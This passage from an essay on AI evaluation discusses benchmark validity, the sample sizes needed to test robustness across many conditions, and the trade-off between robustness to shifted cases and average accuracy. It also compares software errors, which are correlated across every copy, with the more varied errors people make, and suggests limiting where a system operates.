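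*Humanity's First Exam* follows much of this advice. It aims each seed question at a single skill, reports margins of error, and keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private. But its questions don't represent everyday use, which is acceptable in a test of weak points.

A well-intentioned benchmark can still be an invalid test. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's reviewers had recently graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge four others because too little information was published about them.

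### The case against demanding robustness to everything

No model can withstand every shift, as the example of cats relabelled as dogs illustrates, so regulators and buyers could not prevent all failures by demanding that models do so. Even requiring models to withstand only foreseeable shifts has serious drawbacks.

Testing alone takes a lot of data. To measure an accuracy of about 85% to within 3 points either way, an evaluator needs roughly 540 items with checked answers. Doing this for each of twenty conditions would take almost 11,000. Conditions also combine, as when a photo is both dark and taken from an odd angle, and twenty conditions make 190 pairs. Testing every pair as precisely would take more than 100,000 items. A hospital or a small company can't do this for each new version of a model.

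Robustness can also lower average accuracy. If the shifted cases, where model A is weak, make up only 1% of use, then in 100,000 cases A makes 4,360 errors and B makes 8,070. Choosing B would prevent 250 errors on shifted cases but add 3,960 on usual ones. Requiring B would therefore do more harm than good unless a mistake on a shifted case is at least 16 times as harmful as one on a usual case. A model that gets better at the task itself can improve on both kinds of case, but a buyer has to choose among the models that exist.

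The strongest objection to rejecting an imperfect system is that a person usually does the job instead, and people are brittle too. More than a quarter of those surveyed about the car wash said they would walk. The raters for *Humanity's First Exam* missed about one elementary question in eleven. Requiring perfection from a machine while setting no standard for the person it would replace can leave everyone worse off.

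Human error is an imperfect standard for software, however, because people make different mistakes from one another. At a confusing road closure, some drivers will enter and others will stop, but a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same mistake until someone updates them. Similarly, a hiring program can misjudge one kind of CV at every company that uses it. Two systems with equal average accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many errors they make at once, and it is reasonable to ask more of software than of any one person.

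A robustness requirement should specify which shifts it covers. The shifts worth testing are those that are common in the intended use or cause serious failures, and the break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how common or serious they have to be. For the rest, limiting where a system operates is often easier than making it robust. For example, a receipt reader can send handwritten receipts to a clerk, and a self-driving taxi can stay off the freeway. This works only if the system, or someone supervising it, can tell when a case falls outside the limit.
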